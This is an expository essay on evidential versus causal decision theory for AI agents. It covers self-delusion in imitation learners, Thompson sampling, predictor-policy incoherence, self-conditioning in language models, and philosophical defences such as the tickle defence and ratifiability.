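An agent that gives up $1,000 because of a birthmark may still be forecasting accurately, since people with the gene do tend to take one box. But conditioning on its own choice can also make an agent's forecast false, when the choice is not evidence about the hidden state and the agent's model treats it as evidence. This typically happens because the agent learned the model by watching someone better informed.

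An agent misleads itself when it infers a hidden fact from an action that it chose without knowing that fact. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error *self-delusion*. For example, a visitor to a city might notice that people who run for a bus nearly always catch the right one. She deludes herself if she then runs for a randomly chosen bus and concludes that it must be going her way.

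### The prize-or-frog problem

One of two boxes holds a prize, worth +1, and the other holds a frog, worth −1. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The agent has a model of many such games, in which s is the box with the prize and a is the box the expert opens. In this model, P(s) is 1/2 for each box, and P(a | s) is 1 if a = s and 0 otherwise.

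As long as the agent only watches, it should condition on the expert's action. When the expert reaches for box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(s = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

and the expert does find the prize there.

Now the agent has to open a box itself without knowing where the prize is. If it conditions on its own choice in the same way, it becomes certain that whichever box it opens will contain the prize, but half the time it will find a frog. The causal projection deletes P(a | s) from the model and leaves the prior on s unchanged, so it correctly gives each box a 1/2 probability of containing the prize.

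Both projections rank the two boxes equally, so the delusion does no harm if the agent must open one of them. It matters if the agent has another option, because the evidential value of opening a box is +1 while the true average is 0. A deluded agent would therefore turn down a guaranteed reward of 0.9 to open a box. It would also give up no reward to learn where the prize is, although this information would raise its average result from 0 to 1.

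The expert doesn't have to be perfect. If the expert opens the right box 90 per cent of the time, conditioning gives the agent a 0.9 probability of the prize, while intervening still gives 0.5.

Ortega and colleagues stress that the intervention is correct only if the causal diagram is correct. Suppose someone places the prize after the choice, always in the box the chooser picked. The joint probabilities of choices and prize positions are the same as before, but the arrow now runs from the choice a to the prize position s. Intervening on the choice then correctly makes the agent certain that the prize is in the box it chose.

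The error disappears if the agent can see where the prize is, since the two projections agree once the hidden state is known. It is small if the agent's observations reveal most of what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues expect this in many practical domains.

### Five arms and twenty rounds

Self-delusion can do more damage when an agent chooses repeatedly, because each choice enters the history from which it makes the next one. *Shaking the foundations* uses the example of a *multi-armed bandit*, a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown chances of paying out. One of the five arms pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows which arm is best chooses it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The agent imitates this expert without knowing which arm is best.

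Suppose the agent tries arm 3 first and gets nothing. A failure is three times as likely on a bad arm as on the best one, so the agent should divide the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, by 3. But the expert is six times as likely to choose arm 3 when it is the best arm as when another arm is. An agent that takes its own choice as evidence also multiplies the odds by 6, which doubles them overall. Its probability that arm 3 is best rises from 1/5 to 1/3 after a failure. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability falls to 1/13.

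Ortega and colleagues print three runs of twenty rounds for each treatment. Counting the choices and payouts gives the following totals.

| How the agent treats its past actions | Best arm, all 20 rounds | Best arm, last 5 rounds | Payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence, run 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| As evidence, run 2 | 17 | 5 | 15 |
| As evidence, run 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| As interventions, run 1 | 14 | 5 | 12 |
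| As interventions, run 2 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| As interventions, run 3 | 12 | 4 | 10 |

In two of the three runs with conditioning, the agent settled on a bad arm. With intervention, it explored more at first and by the end of every run was choosing mostly the best arm. These runs illustrate the effect but do not measure its size. The total payouts are close, at 32 to 27, and the highest payout of the six runs came with conditioning, when the agent happened to settle on the best arm.

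The printed runs also fit the stated settings poorly. An agent that imitates this expert should choose its favourite arm at most 60 per cent of the time, even when it is certain which arm is best. In the first run, the agent chooses arm 3 eighteen times in a row, which at that rate would have a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The simulated expert may have been less erratic than the one described.

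### Thompson sampling

The intervening agent in the bandit example uses *Thompson sampling*, a rule much older than this literature. At each round, it has a probability for every hypothesis about the best arm, based on past payouts but not on its own past choices. It draws one hypothesis at random according to these probabilities and acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true.

Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, trace Thompson sampling to Thompson's 1933 paper on drug trials. If the evidence so far gives drug A a 70 per cent chance of being the better of two, Thompson proposed giving it to 70 per cent of the next patients. This limits how many people receive the worse drug without abandoning a good drug after a few unlucky results. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) contrasts the method with a greedy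 one, in which the agent acts on the average of its beliefs instead of a random draw from them.

Most researchers have studied Thompson sampling as a rule of thumb. Ortega and Braun derive it from the claim that an agent's past actions are interventions. The probability of the agent's next action is

P(a) = Σₛ P(a | s) · P(s | do(past actions), past observations)

and drawing s first and then a from P(a | s) produces actions with exactly these probabilities. The do-operator affects only the beliefs about s. It removes the factor for how likely the agent's past actions were under each hypothesis, because the agent can be surprised by what it observes but not by what it chose. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, prove that under mild assumptions an agent following this rule comes to behave like the expert best suited to its surroundings.

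Thompson sampling uses causal reasoning about the past, but it differs from CDT. Suppose the agent in the prize-or-frog problem can take a sure 0.5 instead of opening a box. An agent following CDT compares 0.5 with the average of 0 from opening a box and takes the 0.5. An expert who knew where the prize was would never take the 0.5, so an agent using Thompson sampling never does either. It opens a box at random and averages 0. For the same reason, it would never give up any reward to find out where the prize is. Ortega and Braun acknowledge that Thompson sampling is not optimal even in ordinary bandits if the agent knows the prior probabilities and discounts later rewards, since an exact solution exists for that case.

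### Conditioning on success

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to turn a predictive model into an agent, which is to have it predict what a successful agent would do. The designer trains the model on records that each begin with a marker for the result, such as a win or a total score. To make the model act, the designer sets the marker to the desired result, and the model predicts the actions that follow. The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, works this way.

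The model then chooses actions with probability

P(a | success) = P(success | a) · P(a) / P(success)

Choosing an action by conditioning on a desired return works if the agent sees everything relevant and nothing is left to chance, but it can fail badly when luck matters. Suppose that half the people in the records took a safe payment of 6 and half bought a lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. An agent that conditions on a return of 10 always buys the ticket, because nobody got 10 in any other way. It has in effect assumed that its ticket will win, so it averages 1 when it could have had 6.

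Hidden facts cause the same failure. Suppose sailors who know the local weather cross a strait only when no storm is coming, so every recorded crossing was fast and safe. An agent learns from these records but cannot read the weather. It conditions on a fast arrival and sets sail whether or not a storm is coming. Ortega and colleagues explain that the agent chose this goal itself, so the goal is no evidence about the weather. If the agent conditions on reaching that goal as though it had already observed a fast arrival, it wrongly concludes that no storm is coming.

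### Predictor-policy incoherence

A model can also be wrong about what the agent itself will do later. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. The agent chooses its present action as if a less capable agent would choose the later ones.

In one example, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best plan is to play three diamonds, which pays 1 for certain. Any sequence that starts with a heart pays 1 with probability 1/2, and all other sequences pay nothing.

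Suppose that a model learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond go on to play two more only a quarter of the time, so they win with probability 1/4, against 1/2 for those who start with a heart. Conditioning on a win therefore gives

P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

The agent starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though a diamond is the better opening. After a diamond, it always plays two more and wins, because no other continuation wins. It favors hearts because the random players usually lost after starting with a diamond. Overall, the agent wins 2/3 of its games, while the random players win 3/8 and the best plan wins every game.

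Douglas and colleagues prove that an agent can correct this by learning from its own games. It repeatedly plays a set of games, keeps the ones it won, and uses them to update its probabilities. In the card game, the agent now always wins after a diamond and wins half the time after a heart, so each update doubles the odds of starting with a diamond. The probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and then 4/5, and the agent's winning rate rises from 2/3 to 3/4, 5/6 and then 9/10. The proof assumes that games have finite length and a single win-or-lose reward at the end, and that the original players take each available action at least some of the time.

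They also tried the method on noughts and crosses against a random opponent. They trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games and conditioned it on winning. With a win counting 1 and a draw 0.5, its average score when it moved first was 0.71. Two rounds of training on its own games raised this to 0.83. But their measure of incoherence, which compares the model's predictions with and without conditioning on victory, fell after the first round and rose again after the second. The model clearly played better, but the experiment does not establish that it did so by becoming more coherent. (The theorem guarantees that incoherence vanishes only in the limit.)

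### What do current language-model agents do?

Language models learn from text by people who often knew things that the text leaves out. A model may therefore treat a sentence it wrote itself as the work of someone who had such knowledge. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in its context, it looks like a statement by an informed writer, so the model may treat the guess as a fact.

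*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports related errors. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. At each turn, it was given a word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they too became less accurate as the proportion of errors rose.

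Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. It resembles predictor-policy incoherence. A transcript full of mistakes is evidence that a careless writer produced it, and a model that continues the transcript may imitate that writer. But the experimenters had inserted the mistakes, so the transcript was not evidence of the model's own ability. The experiment cannot show whether the model inferred anything about the writer or only continued a pattern.

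Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text. Another possibility is that the models worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns from the context reduced it.

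The task also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on a counter that they wrote down and increased by 1 at each step. The counter stayed accurate where the running total had failed, which the paper attributes to the counter's simpler arithmetic.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested a case closer to the bandit example. They showed Gemma2 models a history of choices among ten arms, with the payouts. They had generated the choices at random and then repeated the last one up to 100 times, so how often an arm appeared was no evidence of its quality. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, still chose the most frequent arm 96 per cent of the time. The largest, with 27 billion, did so only 14 per cent of the time, but it explored too little and kept choosing the best arm it had already tried.

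Schmied and colleagues suggest that the habit of repeating frequent actions comes from training on recorded behaviour. That would fit Ortega and colleagues' account, because people who repeat an action usually have a reason, but simple copying would produce the same behaviour. None of these studies of language models ran a more direct test, which would be to hide from the model a fact that the people in its training data knew, let the model act, and then measure its belief about the fact.

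### Remedies and their limits

Douglas and colleagues ran such a test on a small model they trained to open a padlock with fifteen switches by flipping one switch at a time. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game and the other five were random. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code and never made a wrong move. After flipping the last few switches itself, it predicted with near certainty that the lock would open, because the lock would have opened if an expert had flipped them.

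They then trained the model further on its own attempts, including the failures. Their measure of delusion, which compares the predicted chance of opening the lock with the true one, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate hardly changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because it still had to guess the random digits. The expert records were still useful, since a model that learned only from random play succeeded 0.05 per cent of the time. The records taught the model how the lock worked, and training on its own attempts then corrected most of its error about its own actions.

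This remedy requires that the agent can act and observe the real outcome many times, with the hidden state drawn independently of its choice each time. That is easy with a simulated padlock but hard with surgery or an irreversible investment. The feedback must also come from outside the agent. Ortega and colleagues warn that feeding a language model's output back into its training data will confirm the model's delusions.

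Ortega and colleagues propose a different remedy, *counterfactual teaching*. At each step the agent predicts what the expert would do, then acts. The expert, who knows the hidden state, then reveals the right action, and training adjusts the agent's prediction towards it. The game continues from the agent's action, not the expert's. The agent therefore trains on histories in which its own past actions carry no information about the hidden state, and learns not to treat them as evidence. It learns about observations in the ordinary way, from what it sees.

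The expert has to be available throughout training, because recordings are not enough. If a recorded expert opened box 1 and the agent chooses box 2, the recording doesn't contain what would have followed from opening box 2. The trainer could switch to another recording in which the expert opened box 2, but the prize was probably in a different place in that game. Collecting more recordings doesn't help, since the experts' choices depend on the hidden state in all of them. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem, and thought any solution would need assumptions about what the experts knew.

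Further training does not fix every fault in repeated choice, either. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their smallest model on its own reasoning. When the history contained up to ten repetitions, the model's rate of choosing the most frequent arm fell from 70 to 35 per cent, but the rate remained high after many repetitions. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that trained bandit agents became greedier and were more likely than the original model to abandon the best arm for good. Within a game, they tended to choose the best arm either almost always or hardly ever. The deluded agent's runs in the bandit example look similar, but the trained agents may behave this way because they explore too little.

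### Is conditioning at fault?

A defender of EDT can reply that the agent in the prize-or-frog problem conditions on the wrong model. It uses the expert's P(a | s), but the expert knows where the prize is and the agent does not. The agent's own probability of opening box 1 is 1/2 wherever the prize is. With this self-model, Bayes' rule gives

P(s = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

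which is the same as the causal answer. EDT requires an agent to take into account everything it knows, including that nobody has told it where the prize is.

The mathematics behind both remedies supports this reply. Douglas and colleagues show that in records of the agent's own actions, the frequency of an outcome e given an action a is Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s), which is the formula for the causal projection. An agent that learns from such records can therefore condition on its actions in the ordinary way without deluding itself. Ortega and colleagues prove the corresponding result for counterfactual teaching. These results imply that self-delusion is a mistake about which agent the statistics describe and does not refute EDT.

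A causal theorist can accept this and still argue that intervening has a practical advantage. An agent that intervenes on its action leaves its self-model out of the calculation, so it gets the right answer in the prize-or-frog problem even if it copied that self-model from the expert. An agent that conditions on its action needs an accurate self-model, and a new agent has no record of its own behaviour to learn one from.

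But the agent can delete this link only if its model includes the hidden state. If it has learned only which box the expert opened and what the expert found, intervening makes it just as certain of the prize as conditioning does. Intervening on the first card doesn't help in the three-card game either. If the agent sets that card to a diamond and forecasts the other two from the random players' choices, it still expects to win only a quarter of the time. It needs an accurate forecast of its own later choices under either projection.

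An agent may also be unsure how closely it resembles the expert. Suppose it has a hunch about the prize, and believes its hunches have a 10 per cent chance of being as reliable as the expert's knowledge and a 90 per cent chance of being worthless. If it follows the hunch, it should expect the prize with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A causal projection gives 0.5 unless the agent first counts the hunch as evidence. Treating every choice as uninformed would be a mistake here too, though a smaller one than assuming the expert's knowledge.

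The reply does not make the two projections agree everywhere. Training on its own actions removes an agent's delusion about the padlock because the code does not depend on what the agent is going to do, but in Newcomb's problem the content of the opaque box does vary with the choice. If an agent played many games against a predictor that was right 99 per cent of the time about each choice, the agent would find the box full after 99 per cent of its one-box choices and 1 per cent of its two-box choices. Further training on these results would make its forecasts more accurate but no closer to the causal projection. Some defenders of EDT argue that an agent's knowledge of its own reasons also removes the misleading evidence in the toxoplasmosis problem, but this needs a separate argument because the parasite does influence what its hosts choose.

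## Does the difference vanish for an agent that knows its own reasons?

If the parasite makes its hosts pet kittens, it presumably does so by making them want to, and an agent can often notice what it wants. If the agent notices a strong urge to pet the kitten, that urge is already evidence that it has the parasite, and acting on the urge adds no further evidence. This argument is called the *tickle defence* of EDT, where the "tickle" is whatever the agent notices in itself. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed it in the early 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to show that EDT reaches the causal theory's recommendations without using any causal concepts.

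The defence relies on screening off. If the hidden state s influences the action a only through an urge t, then an agent that knows t learns nothing more about s from a:

P(s | t, a) = P(s | t)

We can add an urge to the toxoplasmosis problem without changing its statistics. Suppose 90 per cent of infected agents and 10 per cent of healthy ones feel an urge to pet the kitten. Agents that feel it pet the kitten with probability 7/8 and the rest with 1/8, whether or not they are infected. Infected agents then pet with probability 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2, as before. Petting is still worth 1, with or without the urge.

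An agent that feels the urge has a 0.9 probability of infection. If it also conditions on petting, Bayes' rule gives

P(infected | urge, pet) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 7/8) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 7/8) = 0.9

The factor 7/8 cancels because it is the same for infected and healthy agents.

| What the agent knows | P(infected) if it pets / refrains | Evidential value of petting / refraining | Causal value of petting / refraining |
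|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the urge | 0.8 / 0.2 | −7 / −2 | −4 / −5 |
| It feels the urge | 0.9 / 0.9 | −8 / −9 | −8 / −9 |
| It feels no urge | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 / −1 | 0 / −1 |

Once the agent knows whether it has the urge, the two projections are identical, and EDT recommends petting in either case. An agent that follows EDT but hasn't yet examined its feelings can therefore work out that it will prefer to pet after examining them, even though it currently prefers to refrain.

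### From urges to reasons

Many hidden causes produce no distinctive feeling. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains how Eells extended the argument to them. A hidden cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through the beliefs and desires on which she bases it. Her knowledge of those beliefs and desires, which Eells called a *metatickle*, should therefore screen off the hidden cause from the choice.

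The argument also applies to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor forecast the agent's choice from her beliefs and desires, and she knows what they are, she can estimate the probability that the opaque box is full, and her choice doesn't change that estimate. The evidential value of taking both boxes is then $1,000 higher than that of taking only the opaque box. So if the defence succeeds here, EDT agrees with CDT but gives up one-boxing, which many supporters of EDT regard as its main attraction.

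The defence assumes that the hidden state works through the agent's desires. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a book by Arif Ahmed, discusses Bas van Fraassen's variant of the smoking lesion, in which the gene instead affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that the agent's real option here is to *try* to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene.

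### How well must an agent know itself?

The defence also assumes that the agent knows its desires. Suppose its introspection is right only 90 per cent of the time, both when it has the urge and when it doesn't. If it seems to feel the urge, its probability of infection is 0.82. Conditioning on petting raises this to about 0.89, and conditioning on refraining lowers it to 0.55. The evidential values are about −7.9 for petting and −5.5 for refraining, so EDT recommends refraining. The causal values are −7.2 and −8.2, so CDT recommends petting. With these numbers, EDT recommends petting only if introspection is right at least about 98 per cent of the time.

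The philosopher David Lewis accepted that Newcomb problems cannot arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also advise agents who are only partly rational, and such agents may be unable to tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, and that CDT also demands a lot of agents, who must identify all the relevant causal relationships.

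*Realistic Newcomb Problems* raises the stronger objection that even full rationality does not require self-knowledge. Both theories require an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility, given the beliefs and desires it actually has. An agent could do this reliably without any beliefs about its own desires. Ahmed suggests that the agent would learn about its desires by deliberating, since if it finds itself deciding to smoke, it can infer that it wants to. The commentary answers that this knowledge comes too late, because smoking would still be bad news while the agent is undecided, and the evidential value of not smoking is undefined once the agent is certain that it will smoke.

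### Whose behaviour do the statistics describe?

The probabilities of 7/8 and 1/8 describe how other agents respond to the urge. An agent that follows EDT and knows how it feels pets the kitten whether or not it has the urge, so its petting is not evidence of the urge. If it applied the population's statistics to itself, it would repeat the mistake of the novice who treats her choice of box as if an expert had made it.

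Suppose instead that everyone in the population follows EDT and nobody can detect the urge. If they all believed the original statistics, they would all refrain. New statistics would show no association between petting and infection, and from then on they would all pet. For this reason, Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* calls the original smoking lesion problem ill-posed. The problem assumes that people with the lesion smoke more, but EDT agents would not smoke in the situation it describes.

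Demski therefore built a case in which the correlation persists even though every agent follows EDT. A factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys all the smoke-lovers, whether or not they smoke, and leaves the others alone.

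Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that combines those beliefs with its utilities to choose an action. The belief module has no information about the utilities and cannot observe the calculation, so a robot can discover which kind it is only from what it does, which blocks the tickle defence. Every robot also smokes at random with a small probability ε, so that smoking never has probability zero.

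Suppose smoke-lovers smoke with probability kε and the others with probability ε. The probability that a robot is a smoke-lover is then k/(k + 1) if it smokes and almost exactly 1/2 if it refrains. A smoke-lover computes

smoking: 10 − 100 × k/(k + 1)

refraining: −100 × 1/2 = −50

If k is 1, smoking is no evidence of anything, so smoke-lovers prefer to smoke and k rises. If k is large, smoking is almost conclusive evidence that they will be destroyed, so they prefer to refrain and k falls. Smoking and refraining have equal expected value at k = 1.5, so if ε is 1 per cent, smoke-lovers smoke only 1.5 per cent of the time. The hunter destroys them anyway, and they average about −99.85, whereas smoke-lovers that followed CDT would always smoke and get −90.

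Demski argues that choosing a policy in advance doesn't help, because the robot has no useful position of greater ignorance from which to choose. He admits that the robots are badly designed, but he considers the design a realistic extrapolation of existing AI systems and a fair model of how little people know about their own values. He leaves open whether other kinds of self-ignorance have the same effect.

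A reader of the post used the same robots to argue against CDT. In this version, the robots don't mind being destroyed, and a smoke-lover gets 10 from smoking if the hunter destroys it afterwards but −90 if it survives. Smoking is worth −100 to the other robots, and refraining is worth 0 to everyone. The hunter will destroy every smoke-lover, so they should all smoke. Smoke-lovers that follow EDT do smoke, because only a smoke-lover would choose to. A smoke-lover that follows CDT computes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and refrains.

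The reader traced both cases to an inconsistency in the robots' calculations. A smoke-lover gives some probability to being the other kind of robot but scores that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. If it scored each possibility with the utilities of that kind of robot, its choice would carry no hidden information about what it wants. Another reader defended CDT's answer, arguing that refraining is sensible for an agent that really cannot tell which kind it is.

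Demski replied with a rule for choices between two options, which scores each action by its *gain*:

Gain(a) = E(U | a) − E(U | a, do(the other action))

The agent first treats the action as evidence about itself, then compares it with the alternative while holding that evidence fixed. Under this rule, smoke-lovers smoke in both cases. Demski pointed out that the argument is partly circular, because smoking is good evidence of being a smoke-lover only if smoke-lovers already follow the rule.

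*Realistic Newcomb Problems* describes a case that doesn't depend on random smoking. A gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than do neither. Carriers therefore smoke even if they follow EDT. An agent without the gene likes smoking only slightly, but it doesn't know its own desires and cannot rule out that it is a carrier. With the toxoplasmosis utilities, smoking has an evidential value of −9 if only carriers smoke, and refraining has a value of 0. The agent therefore refrains, giving up a harmless pleasure. The reader's complaint about the robots applies here too, because the agent uses a non-carrier's utilities to evaluate the possibility that it is a carrier.

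### A predictor who models the whole deliberation

In Newcomb's problem, an agent may know its initial beliefs and desires and still change its mind as it thinks. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard version of EDT, argued that the beliefs and desires that count are the ones an agent has at the end of deliberation, because it acts on those. But will an agent that follows EDT reach a point where its choice is no longer evidence about the box?

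Huttegger describes a model by Brian Skyrms that suggests the difference often won't vanish. Let p be the agent's probability that it will take both boxes. As the agent deliberates, p rises whenever two-boxing has the higher evidential value and falls whenever one-boxing does. Let g be the probability that the opaque box is full given one-boxing, minus the probability that it is full given two-boxing. The evidential value of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by $1,000,000 × g − $1,000, so one-boxing is ahead when g is above 0.001. Skyrms assumed that g shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice, because by then it knows its reasons.

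For illustration, let g = 3.92 × p × (1 − p), which equals 0.98 when the agent is undecided. An undecided agent then moves towards one-boxing until p is about 0.00026. At that point g is 0.001 and the two options have equal value, so deliberation stops with the agent almost sure that it will take one box. It would settle on taking both boxes only if it started with p above about 0.9997. The exact figures depend on the formula for g, but any g that shrinks continuously to zero gives a similar stopping point.

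Huttegger objects that if an agent's choice is still evidence about the box, the agent has no reason to stop thinking just because two options have equal value. In his own model, g keeps shrinking as the agent examines its reasons, whichever option it favours. The agent may lean towards taking one box at first, but once g falls below 0.001 it starts to favour taking both, and it eventually settles on that.

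That condition is demanding because, with an even prior, a gap of 0.001 corresponds to the 50.05 per cent threshold from the original problem, so the agent's self-knowledge must account for nearly all of the predictor's success. Huttegger accepts that it may not, because the predictor may know more about how the agent decides than the agent can find out. He says such an agent lacks *integrity*, meaning that its choice depends on something besides its beliefs, its utilities and the decision rule it endorses.

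A predictor who simulates the whole deliberation does not fit this description. It can work out what the agent's own beliefs, utilities and decision rule lead to, with no hidden influence on the choice. The agent may know these inputs too, but it doesn't know what they lead to until it finishes deliberating, so its choice is still evidence about the result of the simulation. The philosopher Paul Horwich made a related objection to Eells, that an agent may know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice.

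One could also question whether such a predictor is possible. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that even complete information about a free agent and her situation would not always be enough to predict what she will do. But the predictor only has to do slightly better than chance, so occasional failures would not make the tickle defence succeed.

### Deciding and performing

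Jeffrey had another way of bringing EDT closer to CDT, again by separating deciding on an act from performing it. For instance, a person who decides to take one box may clumsily pick up both.

Jeffrey called a decision *ratifiable* if the agent would still prefer the chosen act after learning that it had decided on it. A simulating agent can test this by supposing that it has decided on an option a and then computing the evidential value of performing each option b:

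V(b | decided on a) = Σₑ P(e | decided on a, performs b) · u(e)

A decision to perform act a is ratifiable if, given that decision, no option scores higher than a. With n options, the agent needs n² forecasts instead of n, one for each pairing of a decision with an act. Its self-model must also assign some probability to performing an act it did not decide on, since the forecast for that case would otherwise be undefined.

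Suppose that Newcomb's predictor forecasts the decision with 99 per cent accuracy and cannot foresee slips.

| Supposed decision | P(box full) | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Take both boxes | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

An agent that has decided to take one box would do better if it slipped and took both, so only the decision to take both is ratifiable. The same test favours petting the kitten, provided the parasite influences the decision but not slips in carrying it out. An agent that has decided to refrain has a 0.2 probability of infection, so its expected payoff is −2 if it refrains and −1 if it slips and pets the kitten.

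The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. If it also foresees slips, where the agent decides on one choice but makes the other, the box is probably full whenever the agent takes only one box. Whatever the agent decided, taking one box then has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so only one-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey conceded in 2004 that ratifiability does not bring EDT into line with CDT in every case. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, argues that the reasons for requiring ratifiability are causal, so a theory that includes it is no longer purely evidential.

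Ratifiability can also rule out profitable options. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent can take one of three boxes, and a reliable predictor has filled two of them based on its forecast.

| Box taken | Forecast: red | Forecast: green | Forecast: transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

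An agent that has decided on the red box would rather take the green one, and an agent that has decided on the green box would rather take the transparent one. Only the transparent box is ratifiable, and it pays £100, while agents that take the red box nearly always get £120.

### Does a deliberating agent see its options as an observer does?

Frank Ramsey proposed a reason, independent of introspection, for the two projections to agree. He held that a choice may be a sign of the past for other people, or for the chooser later on, but not for the chooser while she is choosing. Huw Price has developed this idea. In 1993, he and Peter Menzies argued that we should understand causation in terms of "agent probabilities". As Price later summarized their view, these may differ from an observer's probabilities. An observer who sees a stranger pet the kitten should raise the probability of infection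 to 0.8. On this view, an agent that regards its own petting as a free act can leave the probability at 0.5, and EDT then gives the causal values of −4 and −5.

One could object that this is a causal projection under another name, because an agent that treats its choice as having no prior causes ignores P(a | s), which is what the do-operator deletes. Price accepts the close connection but uses the agent's reasoning to explain causation, rather than the reverse. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), he argues that part of what makes a relation causal is that it guides an agent's conditional probabilities in this way. Unlike most causal theorists, he recommends taking one box in the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem, where he thinks the evidence still counts from the agent's own point of view.

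He supports this with a bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays $100 and a correct bet on tails pays $50, so heads looks better. A perfectly reliable informant then says that the coin lands tails about 99 per cent of the time when the agent bets. A bet on heads is then worth about $1 on average, and a bet on tails about $49.50. Lewis held that such foreknowledge should override what one knows about the chances, which favours tails. But if the agent can also decline to bet, the 99 per cent figure holds only given that it bets. Lewis's version of CDT excludes probabilities conditional on the agent's acts, so it still recommends heads.

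Price concludes that a causal theorist who would bet on tails should reconsider Newcomb's problem too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adam Bales and Dmitri Gallow reply that CDT can handle foreknowledge of chance events without adding an evidential component. The analogy is also imperfect, because the coin lands after the agent bets, so it is easier to suspect that the bet influences the result.

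Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend the more radical thesis that an agent cannot assign probabilities to its own options while it deliberates. Levi's phrase for this is "deliberation crowds out prediction". If they are right, P(a) doesn't exist during deliberation, so the agent cannot divide by it to compute P(s | a). Levi rejected both EDT and Joyce's version of CDT for this reason. Joyce replied that CDT can do without these probabilities, but that agents may still have them.

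One argument for the thesis assumes that an agent's willingness to bet measures its degrees of belief. This method fails for the agent's own acts, because the agent can win a bet on an act by performing it. Critics answer that the method is at fault, like a thermometer that warms the liquid it is measuring.

Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) rejects the thesis altogether. In one example, a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers could assign probabilities to a choice when the chooser, who has better evidence, could not.

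Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are ordinary. Suppose a detective was 75 per cent confident that the butler did it and is now working out what some new evidence implies. Her old figure no longer describes her opinion, and she does not yet have a new one. They argue that deliberation is the same kind of updating, applied to what one will do. They concede that the thesis is trivially false if "credence" includes any figure still on record. In a later paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, they argue that much of the dispute is about words.

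A program can store a probability for its own action while it computes, so the practical question for a simulating agent is whether to rely on that number. Joyce holds that an agent who regards herself as free need not base beliefs about her own acts on earlier evidence of what she will do, because her decision is new evidence. But the evidential projection depends on how the choice varies with the hidden state, and being free to set the choice's probability does not remove that relationship. An agent facing Newcomb's boxes can make itself certain that it will take one box and still believe that the predictor foresaw that choice.

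## What does an agent lose by ignoring what its choice reveals?

Some choices carry true information about facts they do not cause. If two copies of a program face the same decision, one copy's choice is excellent evidence of the other's, and more experience will confirm the link. An agent that uses causal projection ignores this evidence when it compares its options.

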